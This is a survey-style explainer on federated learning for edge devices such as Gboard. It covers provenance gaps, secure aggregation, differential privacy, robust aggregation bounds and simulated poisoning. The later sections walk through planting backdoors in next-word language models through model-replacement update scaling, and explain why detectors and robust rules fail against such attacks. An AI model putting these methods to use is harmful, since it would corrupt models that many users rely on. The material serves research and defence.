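# Federated, reinforcement and transfer learning on edge devices: provenance, poisoning and auditing

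## How models are trained on edge devices, and what provenance means there

An edge device, such as a phone, car, camera, sensor or hospital scanner, sits at the outer end of a network, where data originates. These devices used to send their data to a data centre for training. Edge learning moves some or all of the training onto the devices, which saves bandwidth and keeps private data closer to its owner. *Training Machine Learning models at the Edge* (Khouas, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2024) points out that, besides having a weak processor, a single device rarely holds enough data to train a model from scratch. So devices either pool what they learn or start from a model someone else has trained.

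Federated learning is the usual way to train a shared model on data from many devices. Each participant, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data, which it keeps. It then sends an update to a server called the aggregator. The update is the difference between the model the client received and the model it has after local training. The aggregator combines the clients' updates into the next shared model. Google researchers coined the name in 2016, and Google was an early user of the method in its phone keyboard, Gboard. Gboard's next-word model, a small language model that suggests "soon" after someone types "see you", is one of the best-documented cases.

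*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. In cross-device federated learning, the clients are phones or sensors, possibly billions of them. The server cannot address a particular client, and the design assumes that most clients will take part in a task only once. In cross-silo federated learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals or banks, typically 2 to 100 of them, each with a name and almost always online. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study of practitioners, makes the same distinction and adds that the best-known production systems, such as Gboard, are cross-device.

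### One round of federated averaging

Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*, describe how Google's system ran a round. Phones that are idle, charging and on an unmetered network check in with the server. The server picks a few hundred. It typically invites 130% of the number it needs, because 6 to 10% of phones drop out on average and it wants to be free to ignore the slow ones. Each chosen phone downloads the current model along with a plan of what to compute, and trains on its own stored text: the model guesses the next word, the software compares the guess with the word the person really typed, and it nudges the weights so that this word becomes likelier. Nobody has to label anything, since typed text supplies its own answers. The phone then sends its update, and the aggregator applies this rule:

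next model = current model + (server rate / n) × the sum of the client updates

Here n is the number of clients whose updates arrived, and the server rate sets how far the model moves. If a weight is 100 and three clients send updates of 2, 3 and 10, the updates sum to 15 and average 5. The new weight is 105 at a server rate of 1, or 102.5 at a rate of 0.5. The 2019 Gboard model had about 1.4 million weights, and the same arithmetic applied to each.

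The rule has several variants, and some of the differences matter for security. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) let n stand for all participants rather than those in the round, so the same rate means something different in their paper. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the original algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. It weights each client by the number of examples it holds, which gives clients a reason to overstate that number. If the client with the update of 10 claims eight examples and the others claim one each, the average rises from 5 to 8.5. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks, uses the unweighted average for this reason. *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate* (2020) writes the rule with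 a general aggregation function in place of the average. That function can be a robust aggregation rule, which limits the influence of outlying updates.

Federated averaging starts every client in a round from the same model, then averages the weights the clients have trained separately. An experiment by McMahan and colleagues offers an intuition for why this can work. They trained two small networks to read handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and averaged their weights. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random weights, but when they had started from the same weights, it did better on the full training set than either network alone.

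Training the 2019 keyboard model took 3,000 rounds over five days and processed about 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. The model's top suggestion was right 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.0% for an older model built on counts of word sequences.

### Reinforcement and transfer learning on the same phone

Transfer learning adapts a model that was first trained for another purpose or on other data. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained their keyboard models on C4, a large collection of text from public web pages, before starting the federated rounds. This reduced the number of rounds needed to reach a given quality by about 1,000. A phone can also adapt a downloaded model by itself, just for its owner, so that no update needs to leave the device. If the model is large, the phone would usually train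 an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leave the base model unchanged. In both cases, the finished model is influenced by people who never used the keyboard, including those who wrote the web pages and those who selected them.

In reinforcement learning, a policy (the rule that picks actions) produces its own training data by acting, rather than learning from existing text. The resulting record of states, actions and rewards is called a trajectory. On a keyboard, the state would be the words typed so far, the action would be the choice of suggestions to display, and the reward would be a tap. Users can't tap a word that never appeared, so a policy that nearly always offers "soon" collects evidence about "soon" and little else. Bonawitz and colleagues list only supervised applications for their system, meaning training on known right answers. But their example of a typical local data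 store is a database of the suggestions an app has shown and whether the user accepted them, which already contains most of a trajectory.

One product could easily combine all of these methods. For example, a company might pretrain a language model on web text, refine it in federated rounds, train a policy on users' taps to choose which of the model's suggestions to show, and have each phone fit an adapter to its owner's habits. A bad suggestion on one phone could then come from the web text, the federated updates, the tap data or the owner's own data.

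### The training feedback loop

A deployed model influences behaviour, the behaviour becomes data, and the data train the next model. For a keyboard the cycle runs as follows.

The process begins with enrolment. A phone is eligible if its owner has the app and leaves the training setting on, and if it passes attestation, a signed hardware statement of which software a machine is running. The app then saves typed text, or suggestions and the user's reactions to them, in a local store, and deletes old entries after a set time. Phones train the model locally and upload their updates to be aggregated, over thousands of rounds. Engineers test candidate models on phones they have held out of training, then run a live trial in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one. They usually release a model in stages so that they can withdraw a bad one early. The released model then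 changes what people write. Millions of people see different suggestions, and some of them tap "soon" where they would have typed "later". The app saves these taps as new data in the local store, where a tapped word looks just like a typed one unless the app marks it.

Only some of the people who type contribute to this training loop. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, report that 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese model trained on Google's older system over 38 days. Another 20.5 million never received work from the server, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. Phones that were often available, or available at unpopular hours, were more likely to contribute.

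The speed of the feedback loop depends on the system's design. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe models that participants keep updating throughout deployment, which gives an attacker repeated chances. In the system of Bonawitz and colleagues, a model in training shows users no suggestions, so the loop completes once per release rather than once per training round. A policy that learned while in use would complete the loop with every suggestion.

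Gboard's newest system changes the middle of the loop by moving training off the phone. According to Daly and colleagues in the 2026 paper, phones upload their encrypted training data, and training runs in trusted execution environments, which are hardware-isolated areas whose contents the machine's owner is meant to be unable to read or alter. The operator still cannot look at the data, but the system no longer fits the definition of federated learning given above. *Federated Learning in Practice*, an earlier review from Google (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024), had already proposed defining the field by what clients control rather than where the computation happens.

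### What a provenance record holds, and what goes missing

Data provenance is a checkable record of where training data came from, who handled it and what was done to it. In a data centre, a good record lists the source of each file or example, the date and terms of collection, and later steps such as filtering, labelling or removing duplicates. It also links each model to the training run that produced it, including the code, settings and fixed version of the dataset used. Many centralised projects keep less complete records, but their data are in one place, so someone could still inspect them later.

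Cross-device federated learning loses entries at every stage of the loop:

| Stage | Entry in a full centralised record | What the operator has in the cross-device case |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Named source, terms of use | A sign that the device and app are genuine, no identity |
| Data capture | The examples, with date and origin | Nothing; the examples stay on the phone until they expire |
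| Local training | Code, settings, order of the data | The plan it sent out, without proof that the phone followed it |
| Upload | A log that links each file to a sender | No lasting link between update and phone |
| Aggregation | Which examples entered which step | A sum or average, and a count of clients |
| Testing | Test set, scores, overlap with training data | Summary scores; no way to look for overlap |
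| Release | Model version tied to a dataset version | Model version tied to a series of rounds |
| Changed behaviour | Which users saw which model's output | Release and trial records, at the level of groups |
| New data | A mark on examples that the model influenced | Nothing, unless the app writes such a mark on the phone |

Most of these gaps are deliberate. McMahan and colleagues argued from the start that there is no reason to store an update once the server has applied it, and that the algorithm does not need the sender's identity. Bonawitz and colleagues keep updates only in memory, so that an intruder in the data centre cannot steal logs of them. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) adds that the service discards the attestation token and the sender's network address before aggregation. Xu and colleagues could only estimate the number of phones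 behind each of their models, at between 0.8 and 16.6 million.

An operator could keep the updates for auditors, but they can reveal what users typed. In *Two Models are Better than One*, Suliman and Leith (2022) attacked the type of next-word model that Gboard uses. From the updates, they recovered with high accuracy the words a user had typed, and much of their order. Training in small batches and adding noise on the phone did not stop the attack. A log of individual updates is therefore close to a log of private messages, and anyone who wants one for provenance has to justify the privacy risk.

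The intermediate models are kept. Zhang and colleagues write that engineers with the right permissions may access the model after each round. An investigator who finds a strange suggestion could in principle check these versions to find the round in which it first appeared, but could not trace it further than the several hundred or several thousand anonymous phones that took part in that round.

Provenance is easier to track in the cross-silo case. A hospital can keep a full record of its patients' scans, and the aggregator knows which hospital it is dealing with. But the aggregator lacks access to that record, which is held by the party whose contribution is in question.

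### Poisoned data, poisoned updates and fake clients

In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the model through its training data. For example, someone types "see you at Joe's Diner" ten thousand times on a phone running the genuine app, and the app trains on that text as usual. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the update itself, either by altering the software or by writing the numbers directly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced the term "model poisoning" in 2018, arguing that federated learning gives each participant direct influence over the weights, which someone who only supplies data doesn't have.

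Both routes can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. A backdoored keyboard model predicts normally except after certain phrases, when it suggests the attacker's word. Researchers measure backdoors by the attack success rate, the share of test inputs containing the attacker's trigger that produce the attacker's chosen output. Accuracy on ordinary inputs can stay unchanged, so the testing stage of the loop may not detect the backdoor.

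An attacker can also create many fake clients, called Sybils, and a thousand emulated phones would carry a thousand times the weight of one. Attestation is the main barrier here, because it lets the server reject devices that are not genuine without learning whose they are. Bonawitz and colleagues concede that a content farm with real, unmodified phones passes the check and can still steer the model, and their paper leaves that problem open.

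Heterogeneous data, meaning data that differs systematically from client to client, makes all this hard to spot. No single person's typing resembles the population's. A nurse who types drug names all day, or a speaker of a dialect, sends an unusual update for good reasons. In the example above, the client that sent 10 while the others sent 2 and 3 may be an attacker or the nurse, and a rule that throws out the 10 will discard the nurse's update as well as an attacker's.

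### Secure aggregation in numbers

At least an aggregator that sees 2, 3 and 10 knows there is something to ask about. Secure aggregation removes even that. It is a protocol that shows the aggregator only the sum of the updates and no single one. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, a mask; one of the two adds it to its update and the other subtracts it. *LightSecAgg* (2021) lays the scheme out for three clients, and the same layout with small invented numbers looks like this:

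| | Update | Mask of clients 1 and 2 (5) | Mask of clients 1 and 3 (−4) | Mask of clients 2 and 3 (7) | Message sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 2 | +5 | −4 | | 3 |
| Client 2 | 3 | −5 | | +7 | 5 |
| Client 3 | 10 | | +4 | −7 | 7 |
| Sum | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The server receives 3, 5 and 7, adds them to get 15 and updates the model as before. It can no longer see that client 3 sent an outlier, but the outlier still raises the average from 2.5 to 5. Real masks are far larger than the updates they cover. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) explains that clients draw them uniformly from a fixed range of whole numbers that wraps around like a clock, so each message on its own looks random.

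Masking must also handle phones that drop out. Suppose client 3 goes offline after the masks are agreed but before it sends anything. The server then holds 3 + 5 = 8, although the two remaining updates sum to 5. The extra 3 comes from the masks shared with client 3 (−4 and 7), which its message would have cancelled. To make recovery possible, clients split the secrets behind their masks into shares beforehand and distribute them to one another, so that enough surviving clients can together rebuild a missing client's masks. *FederBoost* (2020) describes how a dishonest server can exploit this. The server receives client 3's message, 7, but pretends that client 3 has dropped out, asks the others for the masks, and computes client 3's update as 7 − 4 + 7 = 10. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) prevents this by giving each client a second, private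 mask, also split into shares. For any one client, honest peers will help rebuild either the shared masks or the private mask, but never both.

An operator can also use Sybils to defeat the protocol. If it secretly runs clients 1 and 2, it knows their updates and can subtract them from the total of 15. Daly and colleagues list defences against this among the open problems in their 2024 review.

In the 2019 system, the server's workload grew with the square of the group size, which limited a group to some hundreds of phones. The server therefore ran the protocol in smaller groups and added up the group sums, which it could see. These subtotals revealed slightly more than a single total would have. Later versions handle thousands of clients at a time, so each subtotal covers more of them.

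### Differential privacy

Secure aggregation protects updates from the server, but it doesn't limit what the finished model might reveal. Differential privacy does this by setting a mathematical limit on how much one participant's data can change what is published. In the usual form, the probability of any outcome when a given person's data is included in training is at most e^ε times its probability without that data, plus a tiny allowance δ. A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee.

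To protect privacy, Xu and colleagues change federated averaging in two places. They clip each update, scaling it down if its overall size exceeds a bound C, and they add random noise in proportion to C when updating the model. With a bound of 4, the updates 2, 3 and 10 become 2, 3 and 4, and their average falls from 5 to 3 before the noise is added. Clipping therefore also partly limits an attacker's influence. With secure aggregation, however, the phone has to do the clipping because the server never sees individual updates, and an attacker who has altered the phone's software could skip it.

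Privacy guarantees in production vary widely. The 2024 review by Daly and colleagues gives ε between 0.994 and 13.69 for more than thirty Gboard language models, which corresponds to factors e^ε of about 2.7 and 880,000. These are worst-case bounds, and actual leakage may be far smaller, but the largest ε guarantees little by itself. A tight bound also makes provenance harder to establish, because if the model would be nearly the same without a certain person's data, nobody can show from the model alone that the data were used to train it.

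### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theorems can show what no aggregator could work out from updates or sums. They rely on assumptions, for instance about how much honest clients differ, and do not establish whether those assumptions hold for a real keyboard app. In simulated attacks, researchers know where the poison is because they planted it. A simulation can establish that an attack or a defence works in a given set-up, but whether the result carries over to a deployed system depends on factors such as the share of malicious clients, which experimenters choose and operators don't know. The same is true of experiments with reinforcement and transfer learning.

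Tracing experiments train models on known sources and test whether a method finds the source of a behaviour. They measure how well the method works when it has the records it needs, which it may not have in a deployed cross-device system. Cryptographic prototypes use commitments, which fix a value without revealing it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden values is true without revealing anything else about them. A working prototype shows that a proof is possible and what resources it needs. The proof can show that a client computed its update correctly from the data it committed to, but an update computed correctly from poisoned text also passes.

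Accounts of deployed systems show what engineers have run at scale, but the operators nearly always write these accounts themselves. Surveys and interviews record what practitioners say they do. An incident report can prove that a failure happened at least once. A lack of reports proves much less here than it would elsewhere, because if a system keeps no individual updates, a successful attack on it might leave nobody able to report it.

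## Theory: what an aggregator can tell from updates alone

Most theory about poisoning assumes that the aggregator receives each client's update separately and unmasked, and that it has a reliable upper limit on the number of malicious clients. A real aggregator lacks these advantages. Even with them, there are some things it could not infer from the updates, whatever aggregation rule it used.

### Four robust aggregation rules

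Suppose nine clients train a model with a single weight. Seven send an update of 0 and two send 10, so the plain average is about 2.22.

Norm bounding clips updates as differential privacy does, but adds no noise. With a bound of 4, the two 10s count as 4s and the average drops to 0.89. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each model weight. The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values for each weight and averages the rest, where f is the number of malicious clients the operator wants to withstand. In this example the median is 0, and so is the trimmed mean with f = 2.

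Krum, as defined in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), compares whole updates. ("Byzantine" is the field's word for a participant that may do anything.) For each update, the aggregator adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then keeps the one update with the smallest total. With nine clients and f = 2, each total covers five neighbours. An update of 0 has five neighbours at 0, so its total is 0. An update of 10 has one neighbour at 10 and four at 0, so its total is 400. Krum returns 0 and discards the other eight updates.

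The theorems about such rules mostly promise closeness to the honest mean. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, call a rule robust with coefficient κ if the following holds for every group of n − f clients that might be the honest ones:

squared distance from the output to the group's mean ≤ κ × the group's average squared distance from its own mean

A smaller κ is better, and no rule can get below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.4 for the nine clients. The trimmed mean's κ shrinks with the malicious share, while the median's stays roughly constant even when there are few attackers. If the aggregator uses a good enough rule in every round, the model approaches a point where the honest clients' average loss (a measure of its prediction error) is close to its minimum. For neural networks, the guarantee is only that the model reaches a point where small changes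 to the weights barely alter that loss.

Centred clipping, a modified form of norm bounding, has a guarantee of this type. It measures each update from a guess at the mean of the honest updates instead of from zero. The proof that Karimireddy and colleagues cite holds when at most 10% of clients are malicious and the clipping radius is suitable, which depends on how much honest clients differ.

These theorems don't rule out a backdoor, because they concern the honest clients' loss, which a backdoor need not change if no honest person ever types the trigger phrase. Karimireddy and colleagues say they are concerned with overall accuracy, and describe backdoors as an open problem. A robust rule may still weaken a backdoor by shrinking the update that carries it, but only experiments can show this.

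### Why every rule must sometimes be wrong

The right answer is 2.22 if all nine clients are honest and the two 10s come from unusual but genuine data, but 0 if those two clients are malicious.

| Rule | Output | Error if all nine are honest | Error if the two 10s are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.22 | 0 | 2.22 |
| Norm bounding at 4 | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| Median, trimmed mean or Krum | 0 | 2.22 | 0 |
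| Halfway point | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

The aggregator receives the same nine numbers in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same output in both. The correct values are 0 in one case and 2.22 in the other, so that output is wrong by at least 1.11 in at least one of them. Longer training doesn't help, because the clients would keep sending the same reports.

The two 10s may instead be honest, and two of the clients that sent 0 may be malicious and have copied their neighbours. The honest mean is then 20/7, or 2.86. The updates are the same as when the 10s are malicious, so a rule that has to allow for both cases errs by at least 1.43 in one of them. Karimireddy and colleagues used this idea in an attack called mimic, in which all the malicious clients copy one honest client, so no filter can remove the copies without also removing the original.

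### The lower bounds for heterogeneous data

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version of this argument. They showed that every training algorithm has an error of at least a constant times δζ²/μ on some sets of clients. Here δ is the malicious share of clients, ζ² is an upper bound on how much honest clients differ, and μ is the smallest curvature of the honest clients' loss, which determines how steeply the loss must rise away from its minimum.

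*Robust Distributed Learning* sharpens the bound. Allouah and colleagues show that an algorithm can guarantee a finite error only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

and that the error it guarantees is then at least

(1/8μ) × f/(n − (2 + B²)f) × G²

The error is the gap between the honest clients' average loss and the lowest value that loss can take. As before, n is the number of clients and f the number of malicious ones. G and B describe heterogeneity, meaning how much the honest clients' gradients differ. A gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and a client that takes one training step sends a multiple of it. The honest gradients' average squared distance from their mean may be at most G² plus B² times the squared size of that mean. G therefore covers differences that remain even at the best shared model, and B covers differences that grow as the model gets further from it.

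The example of the nine clients illustrates where the formula comes from. Suppose each client has the loss (θ − x)²/2, where θ is the model's weight and x is the number the client sent, so that μ = 1 and B = 0. If the two 10s and five of the 0s are honest, G² is 20.4, and the formula gives 1/8 × 2/5 × 20.4 = 1.02. The best compromise between the possible honest means of 0 and 2.86 is 1.43, and its excess loss is 1.43²/2, which is also 1.02. The two results match because the proof uses the same construction, in which a few clients pull towards a distant point and there are two possible lists of who is honest.

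With B = 0, training can in principle withstand any malicious minority. The limit falls to a quarter of the clients when B² = 2 and to a tenth when B² = 8. Allouah and colleagues argue that this explains why, in a simulation where each client held images of only one digit, the trimmed mean, Krum and two kinds of median all failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

### What robust rules cost when nobody attacks

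Robust rules can do damage even if every client is honest. Suppose an odd number of clients each hold +1 or −1, in almost equal numbers. The true mean is near 0, but the median and Krum return +1 or −1. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit recogniser across 20 honest clients that held different digits, some much rarer than others. Accuracy was 98.8% with averaging, 89.9% with Krum and 80.4% with the coordinate-wise median. The models trained with the robust rules had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits. A keyboard model trained with these rules would serve the nurse and the dialect speaker badly for the same reason.

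Their remedy, bucketing, puts the updates into random groups of s, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. With s = 2, the median's accuracy rose to 95.6%. Averaging makes the inputs more alike, but one malicious client can distort its whole group's average. If the nine clients form three groups of three, the two 10s land in different groups three times out of four. The group averages are then 3.33, 3.33 and 0, and their median is 3.33, which is worse than the plain average if the 10s are malicious. The conditions of the theorem behind bucketing rule out groups of three here, but an operator can't tell that without knowing the share of malicious clients.

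*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) adds that random grouping cannot guarantee to make the inputs more similar in any particular round, so attackers can do the most damage in rounds where it fails to do so. The paper recommends nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it. Combined with the trimmed mean or Krum, this reduces the error to the order of the lower bound, although the proven limit on the malicious share is still below the ideal.

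Karimireddy and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the lower bound. If a model is large enough to fit every honest client's data perfectly, all the honest gradients shrink to zero as training finishes, so an attacker's update stands out. They think most realistic settings satisfy this condition. A next-word model looks like an exception. If one person follows "see you" with "soon" and another with "later", a shared model given only "see you" cannot fit both people perfectly, whatever its size.

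### What secure aggregation takes away

Now suppose the nine clients use secure aggregation. The aggregator learns that nine clients took part and that their updates sum to 20. The median and trimmed mean need the values in order, and Krum needs the distances between them, so the aggregator can't apply any of these rules.

The aggregator can't trace the sum to a client either. Whatever value one client sent, the other eight could have sent values that bring the total to 20. That total could come from two clients sending 10 each and the rest sending 0, all nine sending about 2.22, or one sending 1,000 while the others cancel most of it out. If every update must lie between 0 and 10, at least two clients sent more than 0, but they could be any two of the nine.

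In principle, clients and servers could compute a median under encryption. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) explains that cryptographic schemes handle sums efficiently, but finding a median or a nearest neighbour takes far more computation because it can't be done by addition alone.

Norm bounding is easier to keep when updates are hidden, because it checks each update separately. The phones have to clip their own updates, so someone has to check that they all do. *PRECAD* (Gu, Li and Xiong, 2021) uses two servers that must not pool what they know. A client splits each number in its update into two random shares, which add up to that number on a scale that wraps around. On a scale of 101, 10 could become 63 and 48, since they add up to 111, which wraps to 10. Either share alone reveals nothing about the number. The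 servers jointly verify that the hidden update is within the bound, and learn only whether it passed and what the noisy total is. Cryptographic proofs can also enforce such a bound, but an attacker who stays within it passes either check.

Another compromise is to inspect subtotals. Google's 2019 system, which had access to the sum of each group's updates, could have taken a median of the group averages. But if 1% of phones are malicious and each group has 300 phones, only about 5% of the groups contain no malicious phone. Without a limit on the size of updates, attackers would control nearly every input to the median.

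### Privacy, robustness and accuracy

Suppose instead that the aggregator sees individual updates, and each client protects itself by adding noise before sending. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved that the combination of privacy and robustness then has a price of its own. Up to constants and logarithms, the training error is at least the sum of three amounts:

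| Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|
| d/(ε²nm²) | Privacy alone |
| f/(ε²nm²) | Having privacy and robustness together |
| fG²/n | Robustness alone |

Here d is the number of weights, m the number of examples each client holds, and ε the privacy parameter. The extra error arises because noise makes honest updates more scattered, so malicious ones are harder to detect.

With f attackers and a model of d weights, the extra error from combining privacy with robustness is f/d times the error from privacy alone. This should hardly matter for a keyboard model with 1.4 million weights, which has far more weights than a round has attackers, but it is hard to find an aggregation rule that achieves it. For the coordinate-wise and geometric medians, the proven bound on the extra error is d times larger, or f times the error from privacy alone. Allouah and colleagues match the lower bound with a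 rule that searches the n clients' updates for the group of n − f that vary least along any direction. The search can require trying every such group, of which there are 36 for nine clients with two attackers and about 17 trillion for 100 clients with ten attackers.

The theorem is also narrower than the word "trilemma" suggests. With 100 clients holding 1,000 examples each, it applies only when ε is below about 0.007, which is far stricter than any value in Google's 2024 review. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the theorem's ε covers single examples and Google's covers a participant's whole contribution. Allouah and colleagues note that a different proof would remove this condition but give a slightly weaker bound.

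The conflict between privacy and robustness also depends on who adds the noise. If a trusted server adds it, the two support each other, since both limit what one participant can do to the model. If n clients each add noise of the same strength, the total contains √n times as much noise as one client adds, or ten times as much for 100 clients. Gu and colleagues point out that a malicious client can also leave out its noise, which gives its update more weight relative to the honest ones.

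*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* describes a way to avoid part of this problem. Each pair of clients uses a shared secret seed to generate noise that cancels in the sum, like the masks in secure aggregation. Each client also adds a little independent noise. Unlike the masks, the cancelling noise has a limited spread, so the server can still look for outliers. It repeatedly finds the direction in which the updates vary most and reduces the weight of those furthest out along it.

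Allouah and colleagues prove that, with few attackers, the accuracy comes close to what a trusted server could achieve, and they confirm the advantage on two small image datasets. The method needs an upper limit on the number of malicious clients. Attackers can also tell the server their seeds, which lets it remove the noise they share with honest clients. Exchanging seeds adds little overhead only because clients do it once, before training. A thousand clients need 499,500 seeds, and phones that each take part only once would require new ones every round.

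### Certified robustness

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) addresses backdoors by certifying individual predictions. For a certified test input, the model would have given the same answer if the attackers had trained on clean data, provided that their trigger pattern was smaller than a certain radius.

After each round the server clips the whole model, not the individual updates, and adds random noise. At the end it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model and lets them vote on each input. A backdoor that has moved the model only slightly cannot overturn a clear majority. If the attackers are all alike, the radius is

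σ/(RLa) × √(−½ ln(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²))

where σ is the training noise, R the number of attackers, and p₁ and p₂ cautious estimates of the vote shares of the top two answers. L limits how fast a gradient can change when an example changes. The last quantity, a, is the attacker's leverage: its weight in the average, times the factor by which it inflates its update, its number of local steps, its learning rate and the poisoned share of its data. (The full formula also credits clean rounds after the attack, but at the paper's settings this makes practically no difference.)

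With the paper's default settings for handwritten digits, the formula gives a radius of about 1.3 when one of 20 clients is an attacker and the vote is 70% to 10%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that covers a trigger that turns one pixel from black to white, but not one that turns two. Doubling the number of attackers halves the radius, which is then too small to cover even the one-pixel trigger.

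More training noise widens the radius but lowers accuracy. Xie and colleagues plot this trade-off for each dataset instead of giving a single figure for the accuracy loss, and find that the largest radii come only at low accuracy. The final vote lowers accuracy only slightly. A certified answer stays unchanged but may still be wrong, so they separately count the inputs whose answer is both certified and correct.

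The proof assumes that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), which holds for the simple logistic regression in the experiments but not for neural networks. It also assumes that all attackers attack once, in the same round, though the paper sketches an extension to repeated attacks. The value of L covers changes to an image but not to its label, and the simulated attackers changed both, so the certificates don't fully cover even the attack in the experiments. They are also far from covering a keyboard model that attackers can poison repeatedly.

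### Do the assumptions hold on real devices?

Trimmed mean, Krum, bucketing and the rules designed for private training all need an upper limit on the number of malicious clients. An operator of anonymous phones cannot count the malicious ones. Attestation can exclude emulators but not a content farm's phones, which are genuine devices. Even a correct figure for the whole population is not enough, because each round draws a sample and the number of malicious phones in it varies. If 1% of phones are malicious, a round of 300 contains three of them on average. An operator who allows for six would still get more than six in about 3% of rounds, or roughly 100 of the 3,000 rounds it took to train the 2019 keyboard model.

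Several of the strongest guarantees also depend on each client sending momentum, a running average of its gradients over many rounds that smooths out chance variation. A hospital can keep such an average, but a phone that trains only once has no earlier gradients to include.

Bounded heterogeneity is even harder to check. G and B describe the honest clients' data, which the aggregator cannot see, and it cannot safely estimate G and B from the updates because some updates may be malicious. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues could only approximate the values, using simulated clients whose data they had in full. They also show that the simpler assumption in earlier work, a fixed limit G with B = 0, fails even for fitting a straight line. Under their own assumption, the predicted error in one experiment exceeded the loss of the untrained model once more than a quarter of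 the clients were malicious, which made the prediction useless.

The lower bounds show that, in the worst case, some set of clients would defeat any given rule. They don't show whether real people's typing resembles that worst case, how many attackers a product has, or whether those attackers could find a damaging update without seeing the other clients' data.

They also apply only to an aggregator that has nothing but updates. Karimireddy and colleagues cite several methods that overcome heterogeneity when the server holds the entire training dataset, which federated learning is designed to avoid. If the nine clients were hospitals, the operator could contact the two that sent 10 and ask about their patients, but it can't do that with phones that connect anonymously and may never return.

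## Simulated poisoning of federated learning, and how far it carries to real deployments

Even if the lower bounds allow an attack in theory, an attacker still has to find a damaging update and get it into training. Researchers simulate this by running all the clients as programs on their own machines, usually on public images or text. They make some of the clients malicious and measure the effect on the shared model. Early experiments suggested that a handful of malicious phones among tens of thousands could plant a backdoor. Later work, partly by Google researchers, concluded that realistic attackers could do very little. These studies tested different attacks under different conditions, so both results can be right.

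### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues started this line of work in 2018 with an attack they called model replacement. Suppose the aggregator averages updates from ten clients, and the shared model has a single weight, currently 100. The attacker has trained a backdoored model whose weight is 101. If the attacker sends its true update of 1, averaging moves the shared weight only a tenth of the way, to 100.1.

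Late in training, honest clients' updates point in so many different directions that they nearly cancel. If one of ten clients is an attacker that wants to change the shared model by 1, it can therefore multiply its update by ten and send 10. The average of all ten updates is then about 1, which makes the next shared model close to the attacker's model.

Norm bounding weakens the attack by capping the size of each update. With a cap of 1, the attacker's update of 10 counts as 1, and the weight again moves to 100.1, a tenth of the change the attacker wanted. To move it further, the attacker has to take part in many rounds, and honest updates may pull the weight back in between.

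In general, the attacker multiplies its update by n divided by the server rate. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used a factor of 100 in both of their experiments. The first trained an image classifier with 100 clients, ten per round, and one backdoor made it label cars with racing stripes as birds. The second trained a next-word model with about 80,000 Reddit users as clients, 100 per round. One of its backdoors completed "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Such backdoors work on unmodified input, so an ordinary user can trigger this one by typing the phrase.

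A single malicious client, chosen for one round, raised accuracy on the backdoor task to almost 100% without changing accuracy on ordinary inputs. An attacker who poisoned the training data but did not scale the update failed to plant the backdoor in one round.

The researchers also gave the attacker a fixed share of the clients and had the server select 100 clients at random in each of 100 rounds. With model replacement, eight malicious clients out of 80,000 were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. The researchers give two figures for the number of clients that data poisoning needs for the same effect, 400 in the introduction and 2.5% of clients, or about 2,000, in the results section. Model replacement therefore needs either 50 or 250 times fewer clients. Eight clients in 80,000 would be selected about once in total over 100 rounds, so the result depends on roughly one scaled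 update per run.

### What wears a backdoor down

After the attack, honest updates gradually weaken the backdoor, at a speed that depends on how often honest clients change the same weights. In the next-word model, 94% of the weights represent individual words, and of these, each client changes only the ones for words in its own text. Honest updates therefore leave the weights for a rare trigger phrase almost unchanged. A backdoor on the common phrase "like driving" faded sooner, though it still worked for more than 20 rounds.

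Backdoors planted in the first rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after round 1,000 of 10,000 tended to last. The early ones disappeared because honest clients were all still learning the same common patterns, so their updates added up instead of cancelling.

Some defences did more harm than good. Krum made the attack easier because it adopts one client's update instead of averaging several, so an attacker only needs a backdoored model close to the current one. A median-based rule lowered ordinary accuracy from 19.3% to 16.2% even without an attack. Detectors of unusual updates failed too, because an attacker can also train its model to produce updates that look normal.

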